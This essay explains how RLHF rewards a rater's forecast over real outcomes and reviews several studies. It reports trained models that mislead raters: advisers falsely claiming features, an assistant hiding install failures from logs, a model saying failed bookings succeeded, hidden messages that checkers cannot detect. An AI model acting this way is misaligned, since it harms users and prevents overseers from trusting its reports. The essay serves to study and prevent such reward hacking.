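# Why an AI's foresight of consequences can outstrip its rater's

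## How an AI is trained on judgments made before the results are in

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's opinions of its work. The system produces an answer or a plan, a person judges it, and training adjusts the system to produce more of what gets good judgments. OpenAI's ChatGPT made the method famous in 2022, and companies now use variants of it on systems that write software and carry out tasks on their own.

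People usually rate an AI's output before its results are known. Someone who rates a business plan on the day she reads it, for example, bases her rating on what she expects to happen. Even if the AI foresees more than she does, its reward depends on her expectations, so a plan that looks good to her can earn more reward than one that would turn out well. How serious this problem is depends on the details of the training, starting with how an opinion becomes a number.

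### From an opinion to a reward

The *agent* is the AI system that chooses actions and learns from ratings of them. An action can be a paragraph of advice, a change to a program or a plan for a whole project. The *rater* is the human or model whose judgment of the action becomes the agent's reward.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the method, describes the standard recipe, which OpenAI established with its InstructGPT model in 2022. Developers start with a language model that can only continue a text, and train it on example answers until it responds to requests. The model then writes two answers to the same request, and a rater picks the better one. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that raters compare answers because people score inconsistently, so one worker's four out of five is another's three. Many developers let raters say how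 strongly they prefer an answer, on a scale of five or eight steps, but then keep only which answer won. The winning answer may still be bad, as long as the rater thought the other was worse.

Asking a person about every answer the agent writes in training would cost far too much, so the developers train a second model, the *reward model*, to imitate the raters. It takes a request and an answer and puts out a single number, r. A formula known as the Bradley–Terry model ties those numbers to the raters' choices:

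P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The predicted chance that the rater prefers A is 50% when the scores are equal, about 73% when A leads by one point, and about 88% when A leads by two. The developers adjust the reward model until these probabilities fit the raters' actual choices.

Reinforcement learning comes last. The agent writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the agent to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Developers usually subtract from the score a penalty that grows as the agent's behaviour drifts from where it started. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts that penalty as part of the basic design, since an agent that moves too far can produce answers that the reward model scores highly for no good reason. Some newer methods skip the reward model and adjust the agent directly on the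 comparisons, so the rater's choice still steers the agent.

### Who the raters are

Much of the rating is paid work. Mercor, a start-up that sells training data to AI companies, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). Some of the work requires professional knowledge, such as grading an AI system's financial memos and legal briefs against rubrics, which are detailed lists of criteria (Fortune, 2026).

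Users also rate answers, often with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. In April 2025 OpenAI added a reward signal based on those ratings to an update of its GPT-4o model, then withdrew the update within days because the model had started flattering people and urging them into impulsive actions. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a later one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it was more tentative about the cause. The new signal was one of several changes, and OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding the flattery in check.

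The rater can also be an AI. In Anthropic's constitutional AI, the earliest well-documented case at scale, a model is given a written principle and two answers, and picks the answer that fits the principle better. AI ratings are far cheaper than human ones. Lambert quotes a dollar or more for one human comparison, sometimes above ten, and less than a cent for one from a model. Laboratories do not publish how they divide the rating between humans and models. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human ratings are noisy but not very biased, while AI ratings are consistent but share biases, which then spread through everything the agent learns.

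All these raters answer quickly, as the training more or less requires. Developers want ratings of what the current version of the agent writes, because old ratings help less once the agent has changed. According to Lambert, a typical contract for human comparisons runs for six weeks with weekly deliveries, and data that a team cannot use promptly becomes less useful. A rater who waited a year to see how the advice worked out would be rating a model that developers had long since replaced.

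### Ratings that are really predictions

For some work, judging quickly does no harm. A rater can tell on the spot whether a reply sounds kind or every sentence of a poem begins with the letter g, and Lambert thinks the comparison stage of training is largely about style of this sort. Developers also train agents on tasks that a computer can check without anyone having to predict consequences, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer.

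Advice is different. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that in many settings an answer's helpfulness depends on what happens once a person has acted on it, not on the text itself. The same is true of business plans, public policies and much code. A program can pass all its tests today and still be impossible to maintain in two years, or fail on the first input the tests didn't anticipate.

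Detailed rubrics do not solve this problem. Lambert reprints a rubric for grading an answer to a museum curator who wants five obscure artifacts for an exhibition about ancient mysteries. Its ten criteria include naming exactly five objects, each from a different culture and period, and conveying intrigue. A real curator would also care whether the owners will lend the objects and whether anyone comes to see them. None of the criteria covers either question, and a rater with only the text could not have checked them.

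People who developed RLHF knew that they were asking for predictions. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI, describes the basic strategy as rating a model's actions by "how much we expect to like their consequences". The first difficulty he lists is that consequences are hard to evaluate. But he thinks it is unclear whether the difficulties will become fatal to the approach before AI has transformed society. He wanted the simple version working so that researchers could build better ones on it, including versions in which AI systems help the human raters.

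The hope behind this kind of training is that judging is easier than doing. Lambert says one of the core intuitions for why comparisons work so well is that people can tell a good answer from a bad one more easily than they can write a good one. That seems right for an essay. But when a plan's merits depend on what happens later, telling a good plan from a bad one means working out what each will lead to, and a rater who can't do that gets little help from having the plan already written out.

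### Before and after

The *outcome* of an action is what actually follows from it, including effects that appear after the rating. A rater gives a *foresight rating* before seeing the consequences and a *hindsight rating* after seeing them, whether they really happened or were simulated.

Liang and colleagues define the distinction mathematically. A person talks with an AI system and then acts. Her utility, U, is the sum of how well each later step goes for her, with distant steps counting for less. The foresight value of the conversation is the U she expects, given what she believes when it ends. The hindsight value is the expectation of the same U under a separate model of the world, which developers can run without access to the conversation. The two definitions therefore use the same preferences and differ only in beliefs. Because her beliefs depend partly on what the AI system told her,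 it can raise the foresight value by making her too optimistic. Liang and colleagues trained chatbots on both kinds of rating, with very different results. A foresight rating can also go wrong when nobody has misled the rater, because she may not know enough.

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si and colleagues (2025) collected ratings of research ideas both before and after the ideas were carried out. Some ideas came from human experts and others from an AI system, and reviewers had already scored them on paper. They recruited 43 researchers to carry out ideas assigned at random, and reviewers then scored the finished projects without knowing where the ideas came from. Scores fell more for the AI ideas on every measure. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which revisits the study, reports that the overall score fell by 1.98 points for the AI ideas and 0.63 for the human ones.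 On effectiveness, meaning how well the idea would work, the AI ideas led by 6.00 to 4.83 on paper. After the experiments they trailed by 4.13 to 4.78, but that difference was not statistically significant.

The effectiveness score for the human ideas barely changed. The reviewers had judged those ideas about right in advance but had overrated the AI system's. One possible reason is that the system had generated 4,000 seed ideas per topic and kept the winners of a tournament of comparisons, so its entries had already been selected for how good they looked as proposals. Forty-three projects is a small sample, and nobody trained a model on these scores. But a developer who had used the early scores as a reward would have trained an agent toward the wrong set of ideas.

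Random noise in ratings averages out if the developers collect enough of them, but a mistake that most raters make in the same direction does not, and the reward model will learn it. The usual statistical picture of RLHF makes rating errors look less serious because it treats them as noise. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey that shares its title with Lambert's book, treats ratings as noisy and partial observations of an underlying utility.

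### When the rating becomes the target

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. RLHF makes the rating a target. Lambert writes that the reward model's score often keeps climbing through the training run while the quality of the answers, measured another way, rises for a while and then falls.

*Reward hacking* means getting high reward through behaviour that the designers would reject if they understood it. For example, agents have learned to repeat rare words because a quirk of the reward model gave those words high scores, which no human rater would have done. A more faithful reward model removes that problem, but it doesn't help when the rater is wrong about the future, since even a perfect copy of her judgment includes her mistakes. An agent can then hack the reward by proposing a plan that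 looks sensible to the rater but causes trouble after she has rated it.

### Three plans for a hospital

Suppose a hospital asks an agent to replace its ageing appointment system. The agent studies the old software and the booking records, then proposes three plans.

Plan A moves every clinic to a new system over one weekend. Plan B moves the clinics one at a time and keeps both systems running until the last clinic has switched, which is slower and doubles the work for reception staff. Plan C keeps the old database and puts a new booking page in front of it, so patients get something better soon, but the hospital still has to replace the database eventually.

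A manager must rate the plans today. She knows the hospital well and has an afternoon to read the three write-ups. Her ratings will go into the agent's training, along with those of many managers like her. She likes Plan A because it is cheap and quick, and she has seen staff lose patience with long transitions.

Years ago, somebody added a small routine to the old system that reminds patients to come back when a test result needs a second look, and nobody at the hospital now remembers it. Under Plan A the reminders stop that weekend, and the first sign will be patients who turn up months later, sicker than they should be. Under Plan B the staff of the first clinic would probably notice while they could still fall back on the old system, and under Plan C the routine keeps running.

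The manager's rating today is a foresight rating. It is based on the *rater's forecast*, which is the value she expects each plan to have, given what she knows and can work out. If she rated the plans again after running her chosen one for a year, or after watching a good simulation of all three, she would be giving hindsight ratings, and Plan A would score much lower. The *agent's forecast* is the value each plan has in expectation, given what the agent knows and can work out. The agent has read the old code, and if it has understood the reminder routine, its forecast for Plan A is lower than the manager's and closer to the truth. That difference in accuracy is the *forecast gap*. The reward for proposing Plan A still depends on the score the manager gives it this afternoon.

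## The argument that reward follows the rater's forecast

Written out in steps, the reasoning behind the hospital example is short.

1. When a rater judges an action before its consequences appear, the reward is the value the rater expects the action to have.
2. The agent knows something about those consequences, or has worked something out about them, that the rater hasn't.
3. Training makes the agent more likely to do whatever earned the higher reward.
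4. Therefore, where the agent's forecast and the rater's forecast rank two actions differently, training pushes the agent toward the action the rater prefers.

Premise 1 assumes better raters than real ones, who also respond to length, tone and neat formatting. Those mistakes add to any they make about the future. Premise 2 is less demanding than it may seem. An agent could know less than the manager about nearly everything in the hospital, and the premise would still hold for any plan that involves the forgotten reminder routine.

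Premise 3 describes the training algorithm, so its truth doesn't depend on the agent's motives. The agent's forecast is not an input to the algorithm, so an agent that proposes the plan with the best prospects gets no extra reward unless the rater agrees. But training can only reward what the agent tries, so if the agent never proposes Plan C during training, the manager's low opinion of that plan has little effect on the agent. The conclusion is therefore about the direction in which training pushes the agent. How far the agent moves depends on how long training runs and how often the agent's and rater's forecasts disagree during it.

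### The three plans in numbers

Each plan has a value from 0, a disaster, to 1, the best result the hospital could hope for. The manager thinks Plan C merely postpones the real work. Suppose the agent has found that the old database is sound and can run for many more years, so postponing the work would do very little harm.

| Plan | Manager's forecast (the reward) | Agent's forecast | Manager's error, if the agent is right |
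|---|---|---|---|
| A: every clinic in one weekend | 0.90 | 0.30 | +0.60 |
| B: one clinic at a time | 0.70 | 0.75 | −0.05 |
| C: new booking page, old database | 0.40 | 0.95 | −0.55 |

Training favours Plan A. If the agent's forecasts are right, the hospital ends up with 0.30 when it could have had 0.95, a loss of 0.65.

The manager has made two mistakes, and correcting one can leave the other in place. If she learned only about the reminder routine, Plan A would drop to 0.30 and Plan B would win, which is much better but still 0.20 short of Plan C. If she learned only that the database is sound, Plan C would win, even though she still greatly overrated Plan A.

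A developer who looks only at incidents will miss the losses from underrated plans, because nobody investigates a plan that never ran. Incidents come from overrated plans, which eventually cause trouble that somebody can trace.

Only rating errors that change the ranking affect training. If the manager overrated all three plans by 0.2, the comparisons would come out the same. The example is also extreme, because her ratings exactly reverse the right order. The agent's forecast could also be wrong. If the agent has misread the old code, following the manager's judgment protects the hospital from that mistake.

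### When the problem disappears

Suppose the manager and the agent share a prior, meaning that they would make the same forecast if they had the same information. Let V be the value of a plan, K_r everything the rater knows and K_a everything the agent knows. Then:

- the rating is R = E[V | K_r]
- the agent's forecast is F = E[V | K_a]

If the rater knows everything the agent knows, and perhaps more, then

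E[R | K_a] = E[ E[V | K_r] | K_a ] = E[V | K_a] = F

The middle step is the law of iterated expectations. A person's best guess at what someone better informed will say is the same as their own best guess about the matter. The manager may know things about her staff that the agent doesn't, and her ratings may surprise it, but it can't tell in advance whether they will be higher or lower than it expects. So the plan with the highest expected rating is also the plan the agent forecasts will turn out best, and training on ratings pushes toward that plan.

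If the rater lacks something the agent knows, the middle step fails. The agent can predict that she will rate Plan A 0.9 while forecasting that its true value is 0.3. The harmful errors are those that the agent could predict and that differ from plan to plan. *Informed oversight*, a page in Arbital, an online encyclopedia that covers AI alignment, says that maximising the rating amounts to maximising true value if the rating is an "efficient estimate" relative to the agent, which means that the agent can't predict the rating's errors. The page adds that this is hard to achieve even with a rater smarter than the agent, because the agent may think of things while choosing its action that the rater never thinks of.

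The *informed oversight* problem is how to give the rater everything the agent knows that bears on the rating. Paul Christiano discussed it in detail in 2016. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) credit him with the point that a cleverer rater isn't enough, since some bad actions are easier to carry out than to detect. Their example is a system that writes novels. Even if it were much less intelligent than its human rater, it might copy an existing book and reword it enough to defeat a text search. Anyone who read the two books side by side would notice the copying, but the rater would have to know which book to compare.

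They also describe one AI system that draws cats and another that must check that the first isn't hiding messages in the finest detail of the pixels. With modern encryption, a hidden message looks just like random noise, so the checker can't detect it, however clever it is. Arbital points out that the checker must therefore give clean and doctored pictures the same score, so training can't favour the clean ones.

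The same page has a gentler example, a Sudoku puzzle with many solutions. The agent solves the puzzle and hands over part of its grid. The rater wants a partial grid that can be completed. She can solve the puzzle herself, but most of her solutions don't match the agent's part, so she can't tell whether it can be completed. A comment under the page points out that the agent can justify its answer by showing the rest of the grid, and that it is easy to reward the agent for doing so. The cat pictures can have a short proof of guilt but not of innocence. Real cases have arguments on both sides, and the commenter asks how to elicit the negative ones.

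In the hospital example, an agent proposing Plan C earns a higher rating if it shows the manager that the old database is sound, provided she can check it. An agent proposing Plan A earns a lower rating if it mentions the reminder routine. Ordinary training therefore partly corrects the underrating of good plans that look bad, but doesn't correct the overrating of bad plans that look good.

### Where the agent's advantage comes from

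In the equation above, "knows" implies that anyone who has a set of facts also knows everything that follows from them, which isn't true of any hospital manager or AI system.

Some of the agent's advantage is plain information, such as the old code and the booking records, which somebody could hand to the manager.

Even if she had the code, she would still have to notice that one small routine sends the reminders and work out what happens to patients when it stops. This part of the AI's advantage comes from reasoning, so giving her more documents doesn't remove it. The Sudoku rater is in the same position, since everyone can see the rules and the puzzle. She needs an explanation she can follow, or another AI system's help checking the work.

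The agent may also know its own plan better than anyone reading a summary of it. The write-up for Plan A might include the line "transfer patient records". The agent may already have decided how to do that, including what happens to entries the new system has no field for. The copied novel is another example, because the system that wrote it had information about where the text came from.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) proves a result about this last kind of knowledge. If the rater knew the agent's exact policy, meaning the probability it gives to each action in each situation, and also knew how the world works and reasoned perfectly, then her average rating of the policy would equal its true average value. Her mistakes about single runs would cancel out. In principle she wouldn't need to watch what the agent did, because she could calculate the policy's expected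 results. The paper calls these assumptions unrealistic, and a real policy is a network of billions of numbers that changes throughout training. Getting at latent knowledge, the information a model uses but doesn't report, is a research problem of its own.

### Choosing the best-rated plan out of many

It is tempting to conclude that training on mistaken ratings must make outcomes worse. It need not.

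Suppose an agent can propose 100 plans whose true values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The manager's impression of each plan is its true value plus an error, and the errors are independent of the values and follow the same distribution. Training picks the plan that impresses her most. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, and her impressions have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41, so the winning plan looks worth 3.55 on average. Since half of the variance in her impressions comes from her errors, the plan's true value is on average only half as large, about 1.77.

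| Number of plans | What the winner looks worth | What it is worth on average | Best plan with perfect ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

The plan with the best forecast tends to fall short of that forecast, an effect decision analysts call the optimizer's curse. The shortfall grows with the number of plans compared, even as the chosen plan's actual results improve. The AI-generated research ideas whose scores fell so much once researchers carried them out had also been selected in a tournament, so the drop alone doesn't show that the tournament made them worse.

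A manager who knew how noisy her impressions were could halve each one before submitting it. Her ratings would then be honest expectations, as premise 1 requires, and the disappointment would vanish. The same plan would still get the highest rating, and the hospital would still end up about 0.7 short of what it would have achieved with perfect ratings. This kind of forecast gap reduces the benefit of a good agent, but the errors would have to be more harmful than this for training to be worse than no training.

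The manager's errors may be negatively correlated with the true values, because the shortcuts that make a plan look cheap and quick are what go wrong later. Suppose the correlation is −0.8 and the errors are twice as widely spread as the values. The best-rated of 100 plans is then worth 1.12 less than an average plan, and the best-rated of 1,000 is worth 1.45 less, so the result gets worse as the agent searches more plans. The three hospital plans follow this pattern.

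The errors may also be heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous ones are rare but not rare enough to ignore. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) analyses a reward made up of true value plus an error, with the usual penalty for drifting away from the starting model. If the error is light-tailed and independent of value, the best policy under the penalty improves true value, and the improvement can be arbitrarily large if the penalty is weak enough. If the error is heavy-tailed, some policies can earn arbitrarily high reward while being hardly better than the starting model. They score highly because of a few enormous errors, and the penalty doesn't prevent this. A reward model can make such errors because its score has no built-in ceiling, whereas a person scoring plans from 0 to 1 can't.

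The agent may also be able to change the error. In the table, the manager's mistakes were fixed before the agent wrote anything, but in practice she forms her forecast from its write-up. Liang and colleagues point out that the same is true of a separate evaluator. Training can then raise a plan's rating by improving its description without changing the plan. This seems the most worrying of the three, because a system that gets better at writing persuasive plans gets better at producing errors in its own favour, so it doesn't need to find existing ones.

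### Problems that look similar

Lang and colleagues mainly study a rater who sees only part of what an agent has already done. In their running example, an assistant installs two software packages and the rater reads the log. The assistant can redirect error messages away from the log. If the log doesn't mention the second package, the assistant either skipped it or tried to install it, failed and hid the failure. If the rater thinks hiding is unlikely enough, training teaches the assistant to hide failures. In their simulations, the behaviour switched at exactly the point they had calculated. In a companion example, the rater is too suspicious when the log omits something, so the assistant learns to produce long reports that she would rather not read.

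Their general result distinguishes two kinds of damage. A policy shows *deceptive inflation* when it earns a higher rating than the best policy and makes the rater overestimate it more than the best policy does. It shows *overjustification* when it makes the rater underestimate it less than the best policy does, but gets worse results. They prove that when the policy that looks best is not the best, it shows at least one of the two, provided that events fully determine what the rater sees. The result also applies to the newer methods that skip the reward model.

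An agent that proposes Plan A when Plan C was best shows both effects. The rater gives Plan C 0.4 when its true value is 0.95, an underestimate of 0.55. She gives Plan A 0.9 when its true value is 0.3, an overestimate of 0.6. Choosing Plan A therefore removes the underestimate and adds an overestimate, which raises the rating even though the true value falls. The proof carries over because it concerns what the rater believes about a course of events, whether she is ignorant of the past or of the future.

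The remedy depends on whether what the rater misses has already happened. A complete log would settle the software case, because the failed installation is in the past. No log can record the missed check-ups at the hospital, because they haven't happened yet. Better records would help the manager by revealing the reminder routine, but she would still have to predict what follows when it stops.

Developers could try leaving the rater as she is and correcting for her blind spots afterwards. Lang and colleagues tested this in four small simulated cases where ordinary training had failed, giving the learning system an exact description of the rater's beliefs. The system found the best policy in three cases, though they put one of those successes down to luck. The method can't recover a preference between two things the rater can't tell apart, because her choices reveal only how she feels about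 the mixture. It also requires a full account of what she would believe in every situation, which nobody has for a real person.

The forecast gap covers only the disagreement that would go away if the manager and the agent expected the same things to happen. It doesn't cover disagreement about values. Suppose the manager foresees every consequence of Plan A correctly and favours it anyway, because she cares more about this year's budget than about patients who return late. Her rating may be bad, but showing her the results wouldn't change it.

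The argument also does not require an agent that sets out to deceive. The agent may leave out the reminder routine to get Plan A approved, or it may have stopped producing write-ups that dwell on risks because they scored badly during training. The manager gives the same rating in both cases. Lang and colleagues distinguish their results from *deceptive alignment*, a hypothetical scenario in which an AI system fools people into believing it is aligned while planning a later takeover. Their term "deceptive inflation" does not imply intent. It fits the hospital example a little awkwardly, since the manager already liked quick transitions before the agent wrote anything.

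### Managers who do what the market expects

Economists have found a similar incentive among people. In 1996 Adam Brandenburger and Ben Polak analysed a company manager who knows more than the stock market about which of two investments is better, and who cares about today's share price. The manager favours the investment that the market already thought more likely to succeed. Cummins and Nyman (2002), in *The Dark Side of Competitive Pressure*, stress that the manager avoids the other investment because choosing it would contradict what the market believed beforehand, not because it would reveal bad news. The result is "the decisions that the market wants to see". They compare it with Canice Prendergast's finding that employees whose pay depends on a boss's opinion tend to become "yes men".

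*Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) observes that the original model is small, with two states of the world, two noisy signals and two possible decisions. The paper's own, richer model answers the natural objection that a sensible rater would expect the pandering and allow for it. In this model, an adviser knows the true value of two projects. Project one is worth either 1 or 7, and project two either 4 or 6. The client can also do nothing, which is worth 5.25 to her and nothing to the adviser. If the adviser always recommended the better project, a recommendation of project one would mean a value of 7, but a recommendation of project two would mean only 5 on average, and she would turn it down. So when the projects are worth 1 and 4, the adviser recommends project one 40% of the time, even though both adviser and client would do better with project two. The pandering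 persists even though the client understands all this. She accepts project one whenever the adviser recommends it, but project two only a quarter of the time.

AI training differs from Cummins and Nyman's model in a way that makes the AI case look worse. In the model, two investment firms compete for a client and keep half of whatever their projects earn. Suppose the client thinks her favourite project has a 60% chance of being the better one, and each firm has private information that is right 70% of the time. By their formula, a firm whose information points to the other project still offers her favourite about 30% of the time. This distortion stops when the firms' information is good enough, because a firm that is nearly certain would rather risk losing the client than give up its half of a much better investment. An agent trained only on the manager's rating this afternoon has no share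 in how the hospital fares, so however much more it knows than she does, its reward gives it no reason to hold out for Plan C.

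## Experiments in which ratings rose while outcomes got worse

Liang and colleagues compared foresight and hindsight ratings by training AI advisers that help customers shop, choose a restaurant or pick an online course. They recorded both how satisfied each customer was and how well the customer's choice turned out. Training on foresight ratings raised satisfaction but made the choices worse.

### An adviser that recommends the wrong television

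In the shopping version, a customer chooses among three products, such as three televisions. Each has a price and eight features, including resolution and screen size. Only the adviser can see the full table of features, so the customer has to ask. She has one requirement, for example 8K resolution, and may also want the lowest price. Some entries in the table read "not specified", so even the adviser doesn't know whether the product has the feature. After the conversation, she buys one product or nothing.

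The buyer's true utility is −1 if the product she buys lacks the feature she requires and 0 if she buys nothing. If the product has the feature, her utility is the lowest price she could have paid for that feature divided by the price she paid. The best possible purchase scores 1, and paying twice as much as necessary scores 0.5.

Llama-3.1-70B, a language model from Meta, played the customers in the training, and no people took part. It read conversations with the advisers of two shops and picked the shop whose service was more satisfying. The training used 10,000 such choices for each subject. The advisers were much smaller models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, with about seven and eight billion parameters. In the tests, simulated customers also rated the service from 1 to 5, and Liang and colleagues rescaled those ratings to the same −1 to 1 range as the utility.

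They trained the advisers in two main ways. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a common algorithm for the standard recipe with a reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is one of the newer methods that do without one, and here it used a fixed set of comparisons. The results for Llama-2-7B were:

| Training method and time of rating | Average rating | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, straight after the conversation | 0.97 | −0.71 |
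| PPO, after simulated consequences | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO, after consequences from a weaker simulator | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| DPO, straight after the conversation | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, after simulated consequences | 0.35 | 0.18 |

An average utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the customers bought a product that lacked the required feature, since only those purchases score below 0 and each scores −1. Customers would have done better on average by buying nothing, yet they gave the adviser almost the highest possible rating.

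In one conversation, the customer needed an 8K television and wanted the cheapest one. The table listed two sets with 8K resolution, at $1,860 and $1,438, and a third at $1,010 with no resolution specified. An adviser trained on immediate ratings told her that the $1,010 set had 8K resolution, and she bought it. An adviser trained on hindsight ratings recommended the $1,438 set.

Independent random errors in the ratings would have made training less useful, but they would not have made utility keep falling as training went on, as it did here. The adviser was causing the errors by what it told customers. PPO lowered utility more than DPO did, even though the ratings were nearly the same. One plausible reason is that PPO lets the adviser try new claims during training and learn which ones customers like.

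Llama-3-8B showed the same pattern when it advised on restaurants and courses. Training with immediate ratings also made it worse at tasks unrelated to advice. After training on shopping alone, its accuracy at recognising made-up answers to questions fell from 57% to 50% with immediate ratings, but was 58% with hindsight ratings.

### Why the simulator must not see the conversation

When a customer rates the adviser straight away, exaggeration raises the rating because it makes her too optimistic about her purchase. In the hindsight version, the simulated customer makes her choice, and then a separate model that hasn't seen the conversation predicts what happens next. If the adviser has told her that a television has 8K resolution, the claim may still lead her to buy it, but it doesn't affect the resolution in the predicted outcome. She learns the outcome before she rates the adviser, so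 a false claim tends to lower the rating. Because she remembers the conversation, a pleasant manner could still raise the rating a little.

The simulator doesn't have to be very accurate for this to work, because the adviser can't make the simulator's mistakes more favourable by describing the product differently. Liang and colleagues tested this by replacing Llama-3.1-70B as the simulator with the adviser's own model, which was about a tenth of the size and predicted outcomes less accurately. Utility under PPO fell from 0.18 to 0.12, still far above the −0.71 from immediate ratings. But a shop is much easier to simulate than a year at a hospital would be, because the main consequence of a purchase is whether the product has the required feature.

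Even with the better simulator, utility was low, at 0.18. In these runs the customer learned only about the product she had bought, so the adviser could still mislead her about the others. One customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770, but the adviser told her that only the $950 one did. She bought it and got what she needed, for a utility of about 0.81, and learned nothing that would make her complain. When the simulation revealed the facts about all the products, ratings and utility matched more closely.

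### Two hundred human shoppers

Liang and colleagues then tested two of the trained advisers on 200 people recruited online. Both were versions of Llama-3-8B trained with DPO, one on immediate ratings and one on hindsight ratings. Each person got one shopping task and asked about the required feature or the price, and the adviser's pre-written answers appeared on the screen. They decided whether to buy, then rated the service from 1 to 5. After buyers learned whether the product met the requirement, everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product. The regret rate is the share who regretted their decision.

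| | Adviser trained on immediate ratings | Adviser trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the facts | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the facts | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The ratings customers gave before they knew the facts were nearly the same across advisers, so a developer who collected only those ratings could not tell which adviser was harming its customers. For the adviser trained on immediate ratings, these ratings also did not correlate significantly with how well people had chosen.

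Unlike the simulated customers, these people didn't clearly prefer the misleading adviser, but they failed to notice that it was worse. The study is therefore stronger evidence that the harm carries over to humans than that human ratings would have trained the same adviser. Liang and colleagues checked their simulated customer against people in ten shopping scenarios, with 30 people judging each. It chose the same shop as the human majority all ten times, which is reassuring, but ten scenarios is a small sample. The shoppers in the main study spent about five minutes on an imaginary purchase, so they had little reason to be suspicious.

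### Does the adviser need to know more than the customer?

The forecast-gap argument concerns an agent that predicts consequences better than its rater. In this experiment, the adviser's table already contained almost everything the customer needed to predict. With that table, she could have chosen well and rated the adviser fairly without hindsight, whereas the hospital manager would have needed more than the old code. The shopping study therefore tests private information and influence over the rater's expectations, and provides much less evidence about superior foresight.

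A follow-up makes even the private information look less important. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested the same trained models again, so their results aren't independent evidence, but the new test separates what the adviser knew from what it claimed. They took the cheapest product in each of 1,200 shopping scenarios and made three versions of the adviser's table, in which the product had the feature the customer wanted, lacked it, or had no entry for it.

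When the table said the product lacked the feature, Llama-3-8B told customers the product had it in 11.8% of cases before training on immediate ratings and 67.9% afterwards. When the table had no entry for the feature, the model made unsupported claims in 20.9% of cases before training and 84.5% afterwards.

In those cases, the adviser had the advantage of knowing the table was blank. An honest answer would have left the customer unsure, but after hearing "yes" she expected to get the feature. The adviser's claim created the difference between its forecast and hers.

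Liang and colleagues also compared the models' claims with the probabilities they gave on multiple-choice questions about the same facts. They concluded that training had made the models less committed to reporting the truth, but not much more confused about it. The information the customer needed was often still in the models, which matters for later attempts to extract it.

After training, true but misleading statements, such as praise for a fund's past returns that left out its risks, were associated with larger losses for customers than any other kind of statement, including outright falsehoods. In a statistical model of the shopping results, the loss of utility associated with them grew from 0.49 to 0.89. A rater who checked every sentence against the facts could still miss them. The effect was weaker outside shopping. Across 2,400 scenarios with 100 other kinds of AI assistant, four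 types of misleading language became only about 8% to 10% more common.

### People who accepted wrong answers

In an earlier study, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained one model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. For the main tests, they gave 35 human evaluators three minutes to judge each answer and 10 students ten minutes to judge each program.

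After the model was trained, evaluators approved more of its output, by 6.0 or 9.4 percentage points on the reading questions, depending on the reward model, and by 14.3 points on programming. Correctness barely improved. The share of wrong reading answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with the other. For wrong programs, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The trained model wrote tangled programs that could pass every test an evaluator thought of and still be wrong.

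Researchers have often cited this result, but part of it now looks doubtful. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll reviewed the code and re-ran one of the reading experiments. The training code cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the questions became unanswerable. The reward model didn't see the passages at all, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right.

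Chandna and colleagues restored the passages, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and let it reason in writing before it answered. Its accuracy and reward both rose during training, with accuracy going from 49% to 72%. When they removed the passages but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near the 50% expected from guessing. Access to the passages therefore explains most of the improvement. But even without the passages, accuracy didn't fall as the reward rose, so the slight decline in the original setup may have depended on the older model.

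Wen and colleagues told Chandna and colleagues that the limited information was deliberate, since real raters also lack the time to check long documents. That is true of many raters, but the model in training had lost most of the passage too, so it usually couldn't have known the right answer. The reading result therefore can't show that training overrode an agent's better judgment. In the programming experiment, the code had cut about a third of the problem descriptions, which weakens the result but doesn't overturn it. Chandna and colleagues didn't retrain the programming model or repeat the tests with human evaluators.

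Neither task involves predicting the future. The answer is already right or wrong when the evaluator reads it, but she doesn't have enough time to check it.

### Training on approval from users

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on users' approval can teach a model to mislead. Carroll had already helped lead an experiment that found this, reported in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained Llama-3-8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, a user asks the model to book a trip, but the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Users tend to give a bad rating when told about it. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip.

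In another setting, a user asks whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. If she tries it, the simulation gives her a pleasant first experience, and she rates the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks. The user gives her rating after one real consequence of her choice but before the most important one. Williams and colleagues call this setup unrealistic because they wrote the pleasant experience into the simulation.

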